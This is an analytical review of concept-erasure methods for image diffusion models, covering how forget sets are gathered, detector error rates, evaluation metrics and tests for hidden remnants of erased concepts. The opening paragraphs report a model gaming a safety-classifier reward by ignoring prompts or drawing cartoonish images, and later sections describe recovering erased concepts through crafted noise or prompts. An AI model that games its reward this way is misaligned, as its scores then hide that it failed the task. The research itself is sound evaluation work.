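Han and Li provide clearer evidence that a model can score well by ignoring the prompt. When they trained with the safety classifier alone, the share of pictures without nudity rose from 90.8% after 10 rounds to 96.1% after 50, while the CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 31.05 to 29.84. (A CLIP score of 21.16 after 40 rounds is probably a misprint.) The classifier accepts any clean picture, whatever the prompt. When they trained with the text-based part alone, the CLIP score stayed at 31.01 after 50 rounds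 and 93.9% of pictures were free of nudity, so the text contributed much of the protection for ordinary prompts.

ForceForget also sometimes produces degraded or cartoon-like pictures. This could be another way to pass the classifier, since a cartoon looks less like pornographic photographs. But Han and Li point out that earlier work found the same drift when training diffusion models with reinforcement learning, so the classifier may have little to do with it.

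This kind of training could target watermarks without naming them, because the model adds them to pictures even when given ordinary captions. Those captions could serve as the training prompts, and a watermark detector could provide the reward. Only about one picture in nine would contain a watermark, so training would probably be slower than for nudity, where the prompts ask for it. The model could also learn to draw marks just faint enough for the detector to miss, and only a different detector or a person looking at the pictures would catch them.

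## How is a set of images to forget assembled?

A model trained on a score generates its own examples during training, but most other methods that work from images need a forget set before training starts. If a prompt reliably produces the concept, the model can generate the whole set from that prompt. Otherwise, someone has to run ordinary prompts and pick out the images that contain the concept.

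### Asking for the concept

Li and colleagues made their forget sets for Co-Erasing by prompting an image generator. They made 200 images for nudity and for each object, and 50 for each painter's style. At about one image per second on their graphics card, the largest sets took around three minutes. The prompt "A photo of parachute" hardly ever produced a real parachute, so they added random phrases such as "in the sky". *Beyond Text Prompts* describes the same problem with guns.

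Both teams then used a classifier to discard poor images. Li and colleagues chose one that the attack tests also require, so the same model probably helped prepare the training images and grade the results, as with Geom-Erasing.

### Harvesting with a detector

Because Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't reliably produce watermarks when prompted for them, Liu and colleagues had to find the 5,000 prompts for Geom-Erasing among the captions in their watermark dataset. With one image per caption and watermarks in 11% of images, finding that many prompts takes about 45,000 captions.

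The detector also makes mistakes. Suppose 11% of a model's images have a watermark, and the detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the clean images. To yield 1,000 real examples, the model has to draw 1,000 / (0.11 × 0.90), or about 10,100 images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 1,000 | 111 | 1,111 |
| Clean | 449 | 8,540 | 8,989 |
| Total | 1,449 | 8,651 | 10,100 |

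Only 69% of the flagged images have a watermark. Clean images are so much more common that even a 5% error rate produces 449 false alarms.

An eraser that pushes the model away from the forget set would also push it away from those 449 clean images and damage ordinary pictures. In Geom-Erasing, the captions of the clean images would include the word "watermark", so the model would partly associate the word with whatever those images show. A watermark detector probably mistakes shop signs and printed slogans for watermarks more often than it does bare walls, so the model might stop drawing signs and slogans too.

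The yield could be lower in practice because the 11% that Liu and colleagues measured includes false alarms. With the error rates in this example, if 11% of the images were flagged, only about 7% would have a watermark. The model would then have to generate about 15,700 images, and only 58% of the flagged ones would have a watermark.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. Liu and colleagues required a confidence of 0.9 when selecting watermarked web pictures for their dataset. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of the watermarks and flags 1% of the clean images. At the original 11% rate, collecting 1,000 real examples would then take about 15,200 images, and 88% of the flagged ones would be correct. At one image per second, generating the extra images takes less than an hour and a half. However, the marks the detector misses will mostly be faint or unusual, so the forget set will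 lack them.

A detector's error rates on photographs may not hold for generated images. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compares safety classifiers on both, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged. Stable Diffusion's safety filter scored 0.833 on real images and 0.727 on generated ones, and NudeNet also did worse on generated images. Anyone who uses a detector to collect generated images should first measure its errors on a hand-labelled sample of the generator's output.

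The choice of prompts also affects the yield, and offensive wording does not reliably predict it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had three experts label 8,015 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from four sets of prompts. The most toxic set, from the forum 4chan, gave the lowest share of unsafe images (23%), perhaps because many of its prompts express opinions and describe nothing visible. I2P gave 41%. A set of 30 prompts built from templates gave 76%, but a large forget set made from so few prompts would be repetitive. To get 1,000 nude images, each of the 30 prompts would have to produce about 120 pictures.

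### A person as the detector

When no detector exists, a person can sort the images. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, did this for several kinds of unrequested content:

| Generator and unwanted content | Share of images before | Examples collected | Labelling time | Share of images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church model, watermarks | 11.4% | 30 | about 3 minutes | 0.76% |
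| Stable Diffusion 1.4, stray lettering | 23.7% | 100 | up to 5 minutes | 1.24% |
| Bedroom model, "broken" images | 12.6% | 100 | about 15 minutes | 1.36% |

The broken bedrooms are especially relevant because no single word describes their visible defects. Yoon and colleagues used the labels to train small classifiers that steer the generator as it produces an image, without changing its weights. The same labels could also supply a forget set. At their labelling speed of one or two images per second, a person could check the 1,449 flagged images from the watermark example in 12 to 24 minutes.

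A classifier trained on very few labels is not accurate enough to collect images of rare content. Yoon and colleagues trained one on 20 images to recognise human faces in pictures of tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands. Faces appeared in 68.6% of the generator's images. When they used the classifier to filter out faces, it accepted 28.2% of the images, and 32.0% of those still had a face. These figures imply that it rejected about 87% of the images with faces and about 39% of those without. If a watermark classifier made errors at the same rates, only about a fifth of the images it flagged would have a watermark.

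Collecting examples in rounds worked better than collecting them all at once. In each new round, Yoon and colleagues labelled images that the generator produced under the current classifier's guidance, so the new examples showed what the classifier had missed. After three rounds with ten face images each, 2.2% of the output had a face, compared with 6.8% when they collected all 30 at the start. They consider collecting in rounds too slow for content that is already uncommon, since finding ten more examples could require looking through about 1,000 images.

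Yoon and colleagues labelled the images themselves and saw no risk in doing so, because the images were harmless. That reasoning doesn't apply to sexual or violent images, so there is good reason to label those with an automatic detector where one exists.

### Generated images or real ones?

Li and colleagues tested Co-Erasing on nudity with images from the model itself and with real ones from a scraped dataset.

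| Source of images | Failures, ordinary prompts | Failures, adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 14.40% | 33.90% | 23.89 |
| Generated | 0.85% | 16.96% | 18.77 |

Generated images did better than real ones on all three measures. The real images' only advantage was a slightly higher CLIP score, 0.305 against 0.302. If the test had 118 prompts, as the percentages suggest, there were about 17 ordinary failures with real images and 1 with generated images, too large a difference to be due to chance.

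Li and colleagues explain that the aim is to erase what the model has learned, which its own images represent exactly. They also plotted the two collections with t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a plane, and found that the distributions differed.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the plot shows that the collections differ but not which differences matter. A scraped collection probably varies more in subject, framing and quality than 200 pictures from one prompt. The classifier screening could also have given the generated set an advantage, if the real images didn't go through the same filter. The result comes from only one concept and one method, and Fuchi and Takagi, who used only four images at a time, got cleaner results from real images.

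Images from a single prompt also miss whatever that prompt doesn't evoke.

### What a single prompt leaves out

Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 60 images from the prompt "nudity" with Stable Diffusion 1.4. NudeNet detected 89 exposed female body parts and one male. The ratio was far less extreme on I2P, where the prompts vary much more: NudeNet detected 204 female and 56 male body parts in the same model's images.

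Most of the erasers that Gong and colleagues tested removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. ESD cut the female count by 93%, to 15, and the male count by 77%, to 13. Concept Ablation, which trains the model to replace one concept with another, cut the counts by 97% and 66%. Selective Amnesia, which borrows from research on continual learning, was the exception and removed more of the male nudity. The researchers attribute the general pattern to the model's bias about the word "nudity". A forget set drawn from that word would have the same bias.

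Erasure can extend to content that the forget set largely omits, though. Li and colleagues added generated pictures of nudity to Safe Latent Diffusion. Their prompt was "a photo of nudity", so the pictures probably showed few men. Yet detections of exposed male chests on I2P fell from 43 to 8, about as steeply as the drop from 48 to 12 for female breasts. The model may represent male and female nudity similarly enough for erasure to spread from one to the other.

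The obvious remedy is to use more varied prompts. For *ForgetMe* (2025), a language model wrote 10,000 prompts about cats, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated an image for each. Every image has the same caption, "cat", so only the images vary. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) have a language model list other expressions for the target, and the eraser removes those too.

A language model can't list variants of a concept that has no name. Harvesting can still find varied examples, because ordinary prompts cover many subjects and the concept can appear in any of them. The variety is then limited mainly by what the detector can recognize.

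### How many images are enough?

Li and colleagues tried erasing nudity with 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 images and found the best balance between erasure and image quality at 200. Since that was the largest number they tried, the best number could be higher.

*Beyond Text Prompts* extends the range to 300 images when testing its own method. After guns were erased, the model generated recognisable cameras much more often with 200 images than with 100, but 300 brought no further gain. A classifier recognised the camera in 92.1% of pictures with 200 images and 90.5% with 300. These percentages suggest a test of 63 pictures, in which case the difference is one picture. Ordinary prompts produced no guns with either 200 or 300 images.

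These numbers apply to methods that start from a prompt and use images as a supplement. Chen and colleagues also found that more training data brought little benefit for most of the erasers they tested. Two hundred varied images probably work better than 2,000 near-copies, but no experiment in these papers changed the number of images and their variety separately.

### What else the images have in common

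If every photograph of a person shows the same kitchen, an eraser may treat the kitchen as part of the concept. It may do the same with the trees around a church.

Harvested images are prone to this problem because unrequested content appears more often with certain subjects. Suppose 14% of a model's pictures have a plain white background, and watermarks appear in 30% of those but 8% of the others. The overall watermark rate is 0.14 × 0.30 + 0.86 × 0.08 = 0.111, or 11%. White backgrounds make up 0.042 / 0.111 = 38% of the watermarked pictures, almost three times their normal share. An eraser trained on the watermarked pictures could make white backgrounds rarer, even if the detector made no mistakes.

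Nudity raises a similar difficulty, since every picture of it also shows a body. According to *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' study, the eraser SalUn came to associate the whole human body with nudity because it learned from unsafe images. The study didn't test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with the damage to images of cameras and phones after Co-Erasing removed guns.

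Variety helps only with features that can vary independently of the concept. Prompts can place a cat in a kitchen, a field or a car, so no single background dominates. For features that remain, *ForgetMe* uses a segmentation tool to cut the cat out of each picture and an inpainting tool to fill the hole. The model then trains on these backgrounds, so it learns to draw the scene without the cat. This requires finding the object's outline, which is hard for a faint watermark and impossible for a style that fills the picture.

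### Choosing the retain set

The retain set can show which shared features should stay. In the white-background example, a retain set of random clean pictures would contain far fewer white backgrounds than the forget set. It is better to rerun each prompt that produced a watermark with different starting noise and keep a clean result, so that the retain set has roughly the same subjects and backgrounds as the forget set. The match is looser than in DUO's image pairs, but the pictures come from the same collection process.

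The unflagged images in the watermark example would already be fairly clean, since only 111 of 8,651 (1.3%) have a watermark. The 449 false alarms may be even more useful, because they show what the detector confuses with watermarks. Once a person has sorted them out, moving them from the forget set to the retain set turns the worst errors into examples of what to protect. No published erasure method appears to do this.

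For named concepts, researchers usually choose which concepts to keep by their meaning. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that erasing a narrow concept can weaken others similar in appearance or meaning, even when the edit affects only part of the picture. Xue and colleagues therefore have the language model list similar concepts to keep as well as expressions to erase. *SPEED* specifies a retain set and, for each target, an anchor, which is a more general concept to put in its place, such as a dog for Snoopy.

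Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Memory*, generate 100 training images for each class and pair each target with a broader or opposite concept chosen by a language model. For example, they pair a tench with a fish, a church with a building, and a naked person with a fully dressed one. Some pairings are loose, such as a parachute with "safety gear", which could just as well mean a helmet. A broad category can also include the target. Pictures of fish may contain a tench, and training on them would partly teach the image generator to keep what it should forget, so it makes sense to run the detector on these images too.

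Some methods need no retain set. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) presents one that uses only the images to be forgotten, for people who can't access the original training data. Lack of access matters less when the generator itself can produce the retain images, as it does with harvested ones.

### When only real images will do

Suppose a model draws a particular private person in one of every 10,000 portraits, and a face detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other faces. Only about 8% of the flagged portraits would show the right person. Collecting 200 real examples would mean generating about 2.2 million images, which would take almost 26 days at one per second. For a face this rare, the person's own photographs are the only practical source of examples.

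The published tests don't cover erasing a private person. Li and colleagues erased portraits of Bill Gates, Bill Clinton, Bill Murray and Paul Walker, and *Beyond Text Prompts* erased Amanda Seyfried, all of whom are famous enough for the model to draw on request. A private person's photographs tend to show the same clothes, rooms and companions, so the forget set needs pictures from different places and years, and the retain set needs other people in similar settings.

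A set of images is easier to assemble for a client's logo, because someone can paste the logo onto many unrelated pictures. The pictures then don't share a background, and the logo's exact location in each one is known, so they can be used to train a detector. It is worth searching the generator's output with this detector before erasing anything, because the generator may never produce the logo.

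## How can one tell whether the concept is gone?

The most direct test is to generate images from ordinary prompts, run a detector over them and report the share it flags. For unprompted content, this share is called the ICR. The detector's errors can make it differ a good deal from the true rate.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Let p be the true share of images with a watermark, s the share of watermarked images that the detector catches, and f the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. Then

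measured share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

p = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the detector catches 90% of watermarks and wrongly flags 5% of clean images. If it flags 7% of a model's output, the true share of watermarked images is (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 2.4%. Roughly 70% of the flagged images would be clean.

False alarms also hide part of an eraser's effect. If the detector's error rates stay the same before and after erasure, the true reduction is

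(measured before − measured after) / (measured before − f)

The share of watermarks the detector catches cancels out of the percentage reduction, but the false-alarm rate f affects it. Geom-Erasing lowered the measured rate in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 11.13% to 7.31%. That is a 34% reduction if there are no false alarms, 42% if f is 2%, 62% if f is 5%, and 92% if f is 7%. The same measurements are therefore consistent with either a modest improvement or almost complete removal.

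Liu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for their watermark classifier, but anyone can estimate one by labelling clean images by hand. The sample needs to be large, because ten false alarms among 200 clean images are compatible with a rate from 2.4% to 9%. With 100 false alarms among 2,000 images, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. When the classifier flags only a few images, it is easier to check them all and discard the false alarms, which leaves only the missed watermarks to estimate.

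The same uncertainty applies to the copy of Stable Diffusion that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on watermark-free pictures, which still scored 7.13%. With the error rates in the example, about 2.5% of its images would have real watermarks, left over from its original training. Some could also come from the new training pictures, if the classifier that sorted them missed faint marks.

In another run, the classifier flagged 4.98% of images. If false alarms were equally common in both runs, they could account for at most about five of the 7.13 points, and the rest would be real watermarks. But the other run used a negative prompt for watermarks, which may also have suppressed the signs and lettering that the classifier mistakes for them. Inspecting the flagged images would show how many contain real watermarks.

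A second detector helps with errors that counting can't reveal, such as a type of mark that the first one always misses. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used one nudity classifier during training and another for scoring. They also had people judge 2,000 images from each method, and these judgements agreed closely with the automatic scores.

### What zero detections can rule out

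Suppose a perfect detector finds no watermarks in 1,000 images. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. Any rate up to about 0.3% is therefore compatible with the result at 95% confidence. A service that generates a million images a day could still produce about 3,000 watermarked ones daily.

For other sample sizes, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of images. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images. Alberti and colleagues generated 30,720 images after erasing a T-shirt from a model of handwritten digits, so finding no T-shirts puts the rate below about 0.01%. If the detector catches only 90% of marks, the limit rises by a ninth, from 0.30% to 0.33% in the first example.

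The calculation assumes that the images are independent. Ten images from each of 100 prompts give less information than one image from each of 1,000 prompts, because some prompts are more likely than others to produce the concept. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never produces it, the 1,000 images count as only 100, and the limit is 3%.

A model can pass such a test without any erasure if the concept is rare. If it draws a particular private person in one of every 10,000 portraits, it has about a 90% chance of producing 1,000 portraits without that face.

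### The risk to one user

People rarely generate only one image. If the true watermark rate is 2.4%, someone who generates 25 images has a 46% chance of getting at least one with a watermark.

For inappropriate content, Schramowski and colleagues report the expected maximum inappropriateness. The model generates ten images for each I2P prompt, and the classifiers flag some share of each batch. The researchers then pick 25 prompts at random, record the share flagged in the worst batch, repeat this many times and average the results. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.96, so on average 96% of the images in the worst of 25 batches were flagged.

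Expected maximum toxicity differs from the probability of producing at least one toxic output. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic text from language models, reports the two separately for sets of 25 generated texts. Liu and colleagues blur this distinction in their caption, which describes their scores as estimates of a model producing toxic images at least once.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, Geom-Erasing lowered the share of inappropriate images from 0.39 to 0.09, but the expected maximum, which is the share expected in the worst of 25 batches, fell only from 0.97 to 0.63. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since the worst batch is always worse than the average one. If every prompt had the same 9% risk per image, the expected maximum would be about 0.30. If 9% of prompts always failed and the others never did, it would be about 0.91. The actual figure lies between the two,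 so some prompts must be far riskier than others. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes the same pattern in other generators, where a few outlier prompts still often produced inappropriate images after mitigation.

If 9% of images generated from I2P prompts are flagged, a user who generates one image from each of 25 random I2P prompts has about a 91% chance of getting at least one flagged image (1 − 0.91²⁵).

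False alarms affect the expected maximum even more than the average. The classifiers' false alarm rate is roughly 9%, about the same as the rate that remains after Geom-Erasing. If some harmless scenes regularly trigger the classifiers, those scenes may account for many of the worst batches. The problem grows with the number of prompts. For shocking images, the expected maximum over 200 prompts was close to 100% even at the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, so Schramowski and colleagues used only 25 prompts in their main results.

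That strongest setting also narrows Geom-Erasing's lead on I2P. Liu and colleagues compared their method with the second-strongest setting, which scored 0.13 per image and 0.72 for the expected maximum. In Schramowski and colleagues' own tests, the strongest setting scored 0.09 and 0.60, about the same as Geom-Erasing, though it changes the pictures more.

### Scores that combine removal and quality

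Liu and colleagues also multiply the FID by the ICR and divide by 100 to get a single score, where lower is better. A good result on one measure can then offset a bad result on the other. For example, a model that drew only grey squares would have an ICR of zero and therefore a perfect score.

Their results for QR codes come close to this. ESD improved the combined score from 49.10 to 16.05 but made the FID much worse. Geom-Erasing even got a better combined score than the model trained only on clean pictures (0.46 against 0.49), although slightly more of its images were flagged.

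The two measures also overlap. With clean reference images, removing watermarks improves the FID by itself, so the product rewards the same change twice.

One can separate the effects by calculating the FID only for images without the concept, using equal numbers from the original and edited models. A large change would then suggest damage elsewhere in the pictures. A results table should have separate columns for the removal rate, the image quality and a check on lookalikes of the erased concept.

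Printing both measures also makes errors easier to spot. For one alternative loss weight in Geom-Erasing, Liu and colleagues give a product of 46.46 (here without dividing by 100), almost the same as the 46.42 for their default. But the FID of 6.33 and ICR of 9.34 in the same row multiply to 59.1.

### A model that never saw the concept

Most studies compare an edited model with the original one. Fuchi and Takagi argue that the right standard is a model retrained from scratch on the same data without the concept. To judge the erasure of Grumpy Cat, for example, one would train a new model without any pictures of her and see what it draws when asked for Grumpy Cat. The original model is a poor standard even for concepts that should stay. Stable Diffusion drew Tokyo Tower with the wrong shape before any erasure, so an edit that changes the tower hasn't necessarily made it worse.

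The choice of standard can change which method looks best. After erasing the Eiffel Tower, Fuchi and Takagi used CLIP scores to measure how well the pictures still matched the prompt "Eiffel Tower". The original model scored 0.256, their method 0.212 and ESD-x 0.111. ESD-x is best if lower scores are better, but neither method's sample pictures showed the tower, and ESD-x scored lower because it drew something unrelated. Fuchi and Takagi expect a retrained model to draw some other tower, which would score higher. They raise the same objection to FID and to LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, when the comparison is with the original model.

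Their argument is convincing, but hardly anyone can apply it to a large generator. Stable Diffusion's training set has over two billion captioned images, and retraining on that scale is far too expensive for a routine test. OpenAI also hasn't published CLIP's training data, so nobody else can retrain the text encoder without the concept.

Implicit concepts are harder to exclude from retraining because the captions don't mention them. Someone would have to find every watermarked picture with a detector, and the retrained model would learn from any that the detector missed. The model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on clean pictures approximates a retrained one and takes less compute, but it started from weights already trained on watermarked pictures.

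Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an example of imperfect filtering, since its developers filtered the image model's training data but not the text encoder's. On I2P's sexual prompts, Schramowski and colleagues still found inappropriate content in 29% of its images, compared with 35% for version 1.4. A model retrained on filtered data may therefore still produce nudity, and an unlearned model that matched it would meet the retrained-model standard but might not be safe enough for users.

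### The same prompt with different noise

After erasure, a concept may stay hidden with some starting noise but return with other noise, even when the prompt is the same. Komaei Koma and colleagues call this "probabilistic forgetting." They tested erasers on 200 nudity prompts, first with one fixed random seed per prompt and then with 20 seeds per prompt, for 4,000 images.

With ESD, 28 of the 200 fixed-seed images showed nudity (14.0%), compared with 510 of the 4,000 (12.75%). These rates are about the same, but retrying only the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed produced nudity in 7% of images for ESD, 25% for EAP (a newer eraser that also fine-tunes the model) and 55% for Forget-Me-Not.

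These percentages are per image, not per prompt. If every passing prompt had a 7% risk per image, about three quarters of them would fail at least once in 20 attempts. A single clean image is therefore weak evidence about a prompt. This is also true of the unedited model, where nudity appeared in 70% of new images from prompts that had passed once.

In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on SD-Turbo. They tested ESD and four newer erasers, each in its standard form and in a version trained on difficult starting noise. To find that noise, they kept the prompt fixed and adjusted the noise until the concept appeared more strongly. The table shows the share of images that a classifier rated as explicit.

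| Eraser | One seed, standard | One seed, difficult noise | 20 seeds, standard | 20 seeds, difficult noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 6.5% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| EAP | 6.0% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| RECELER | 22.0% | 3.5% | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| ESD | 16.0% | 15.5% | 20.0% | 8.6% |
| ACE | 13.5% | 10.5% | 14.0% | 5.2% |

For AGE and EAP, the new training seems to make erasure slightly worse in the one-seed test and better in the 20-seed test. The one-seed differences amount to two images out of 200, which could easily be chance. The new version of ESD failed on 31 of 200 images with the fixed seeds, compared with about 17 expected from its 20-seed rate. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, so the fixed seeds may have been unusually hard for that model.

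The November paper covers only fast generators and doesn't guarantee removal under every possible starting noise. Even 20 seeds per prompt is a tiny sample of those noises.

### Looking for the concept inside the model

A concept can be absent from thousands of samples even though the model can still draw it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between steering a model away from a concept and destroying its ability to produce it. They erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back.

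In one test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the edited model finished the picture. Another test added extra noise after every step, which lets the picture move towards alternatives that the model would not normally produce. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and the last column gives recognition of unrelated concepts.

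| Method | Ordinary test | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | With extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All four methods look successful in the ordinary test, but ESD-u and Unified Concept Editing clearly retain much of the concept. Gradient ascent retains the least, but it also does poorly on unrelated concepts, which suggests that general damage to the model may be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues ran the extra-noise test several times and kept the picture closest to the concept, so its figures aren't failure rates for a typical image.

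In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched for starting noise from which an edited model would reproduce a given picture of an erased concept. They ran the diffusion process backwards through the model, a technique called inversion, then generated a new picture from the recovered noise and compared it with the original.

They tested nine erasers on up to six concepts each: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. For every combination of eraser and concept, the reconstructions had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 decibels. This means brightness values were typically off by about 14 or less on a scale of 0 to 255, so the pictures were easy to recognise.

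Next, they checked whether the recovered noise was plausible as a random starting point. They used a measure called relative distance, which compares how far the noise for erased pictures and the noise for everyday photographs each lie from ordinary random noise. A value of 1 means the erased pictures are as plausible as the photographs, and thorough erasure should give a high value. Their example of a good result has a distance of 43, but the highest they measured was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes.

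A single picture also had many possible starting points. For each of five pictures per concept, searches that began from different unrelated photographs found at least ten widely separated noise patterns, so blocking one of them would achieve little.

This is good evidence that the edited models can still draw the concepts, but it doesn't mean that they are likely to. The plausibility measure is the negative log-likelihood of the noise z, which for Stable Diffusion's 16,384 latent values is

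NLL(z) = ½‖z‖² + 8,192 · ln(2π)

The score depends only on the length of z. Random noise almost always has a length close to 128, which gives a score of about 23,250. Any noise of that length gets the same score, even if its values form a pattern that random sampling would practically never produce. The score can therefore rule out some implausible starting points, but it can't show how often a user would encounter the concept.

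Inversion can also reproduce pictures that no model has learned to draw. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result through a model that had erased churches. The model reproduced the scrambled picture, though less accurately (at 15 decibels) and from less plausible noise. Some of the detail in a reconstruction evidently comes from the recovered noise rather than the model's knowledge of churches. A test on a concept the original model had never seen would help show how much.

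Inversion is useful for a concept without a name because it needs only pictures and their ordinary captions. Watermarks would need a different quality measure, though, one that compares only the marked area. If a mark covers 7% of a picture and the model reproduces everything else perfectly, the result for the whole picture can exceed 25 decibels even when the mark is badly smeared.

### Why ordinary prompts are the main test

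Researchers also optimise prompts to recover erased concepts, and methods that pass ordinary tests often fail these attacks. An implicit concept such as a watermark, however, is a problem because it appears when nobody asks for it, and hardly anyone would search for a prompt or noise pattern that adds one. The most relevant measure is therefore how often the concept appears with the prompts people really use and with fresh random noise.

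The test prompts should cover the subjects that users request, including those where the concept is common. Testing only on landscapes could miss a problem with stock-style portraits or vector art. The prompts should not name the concept, because a low rate of appearance could then simply mean that the word has no effect on the output.

Reusing the prompts that produced watermarks when the forget set was collected can make an edit look effective when it isn't. Each of those prompts was selected because one image it produced had a watermark. If every prompt has an 11% chance of producing a watermark, only 11% of the selected prompts will produce one again with new noise, even if nobody has changed the model. Comparing that with the original 100% would suggest an 89% reduction without any erasure. The original model has to run again on the same prompts with the same new noise as the edited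 one, and prompts used in training should stay out of the final test.

For a fixed number of images, generating one from each of 5,000 prompts is usually better than generating ten from each of 500, because the average then covers more subjects. A second round can run the failed prompts with many seeds each to find out whether a few of them cause most of the failures.

Tests inside the model matter more when someone has a reason to bring the concept back, as with sexual images or a private person's face in a model with public weights. An attacker can then choose the noise, edit an existing picture or retrain the model.
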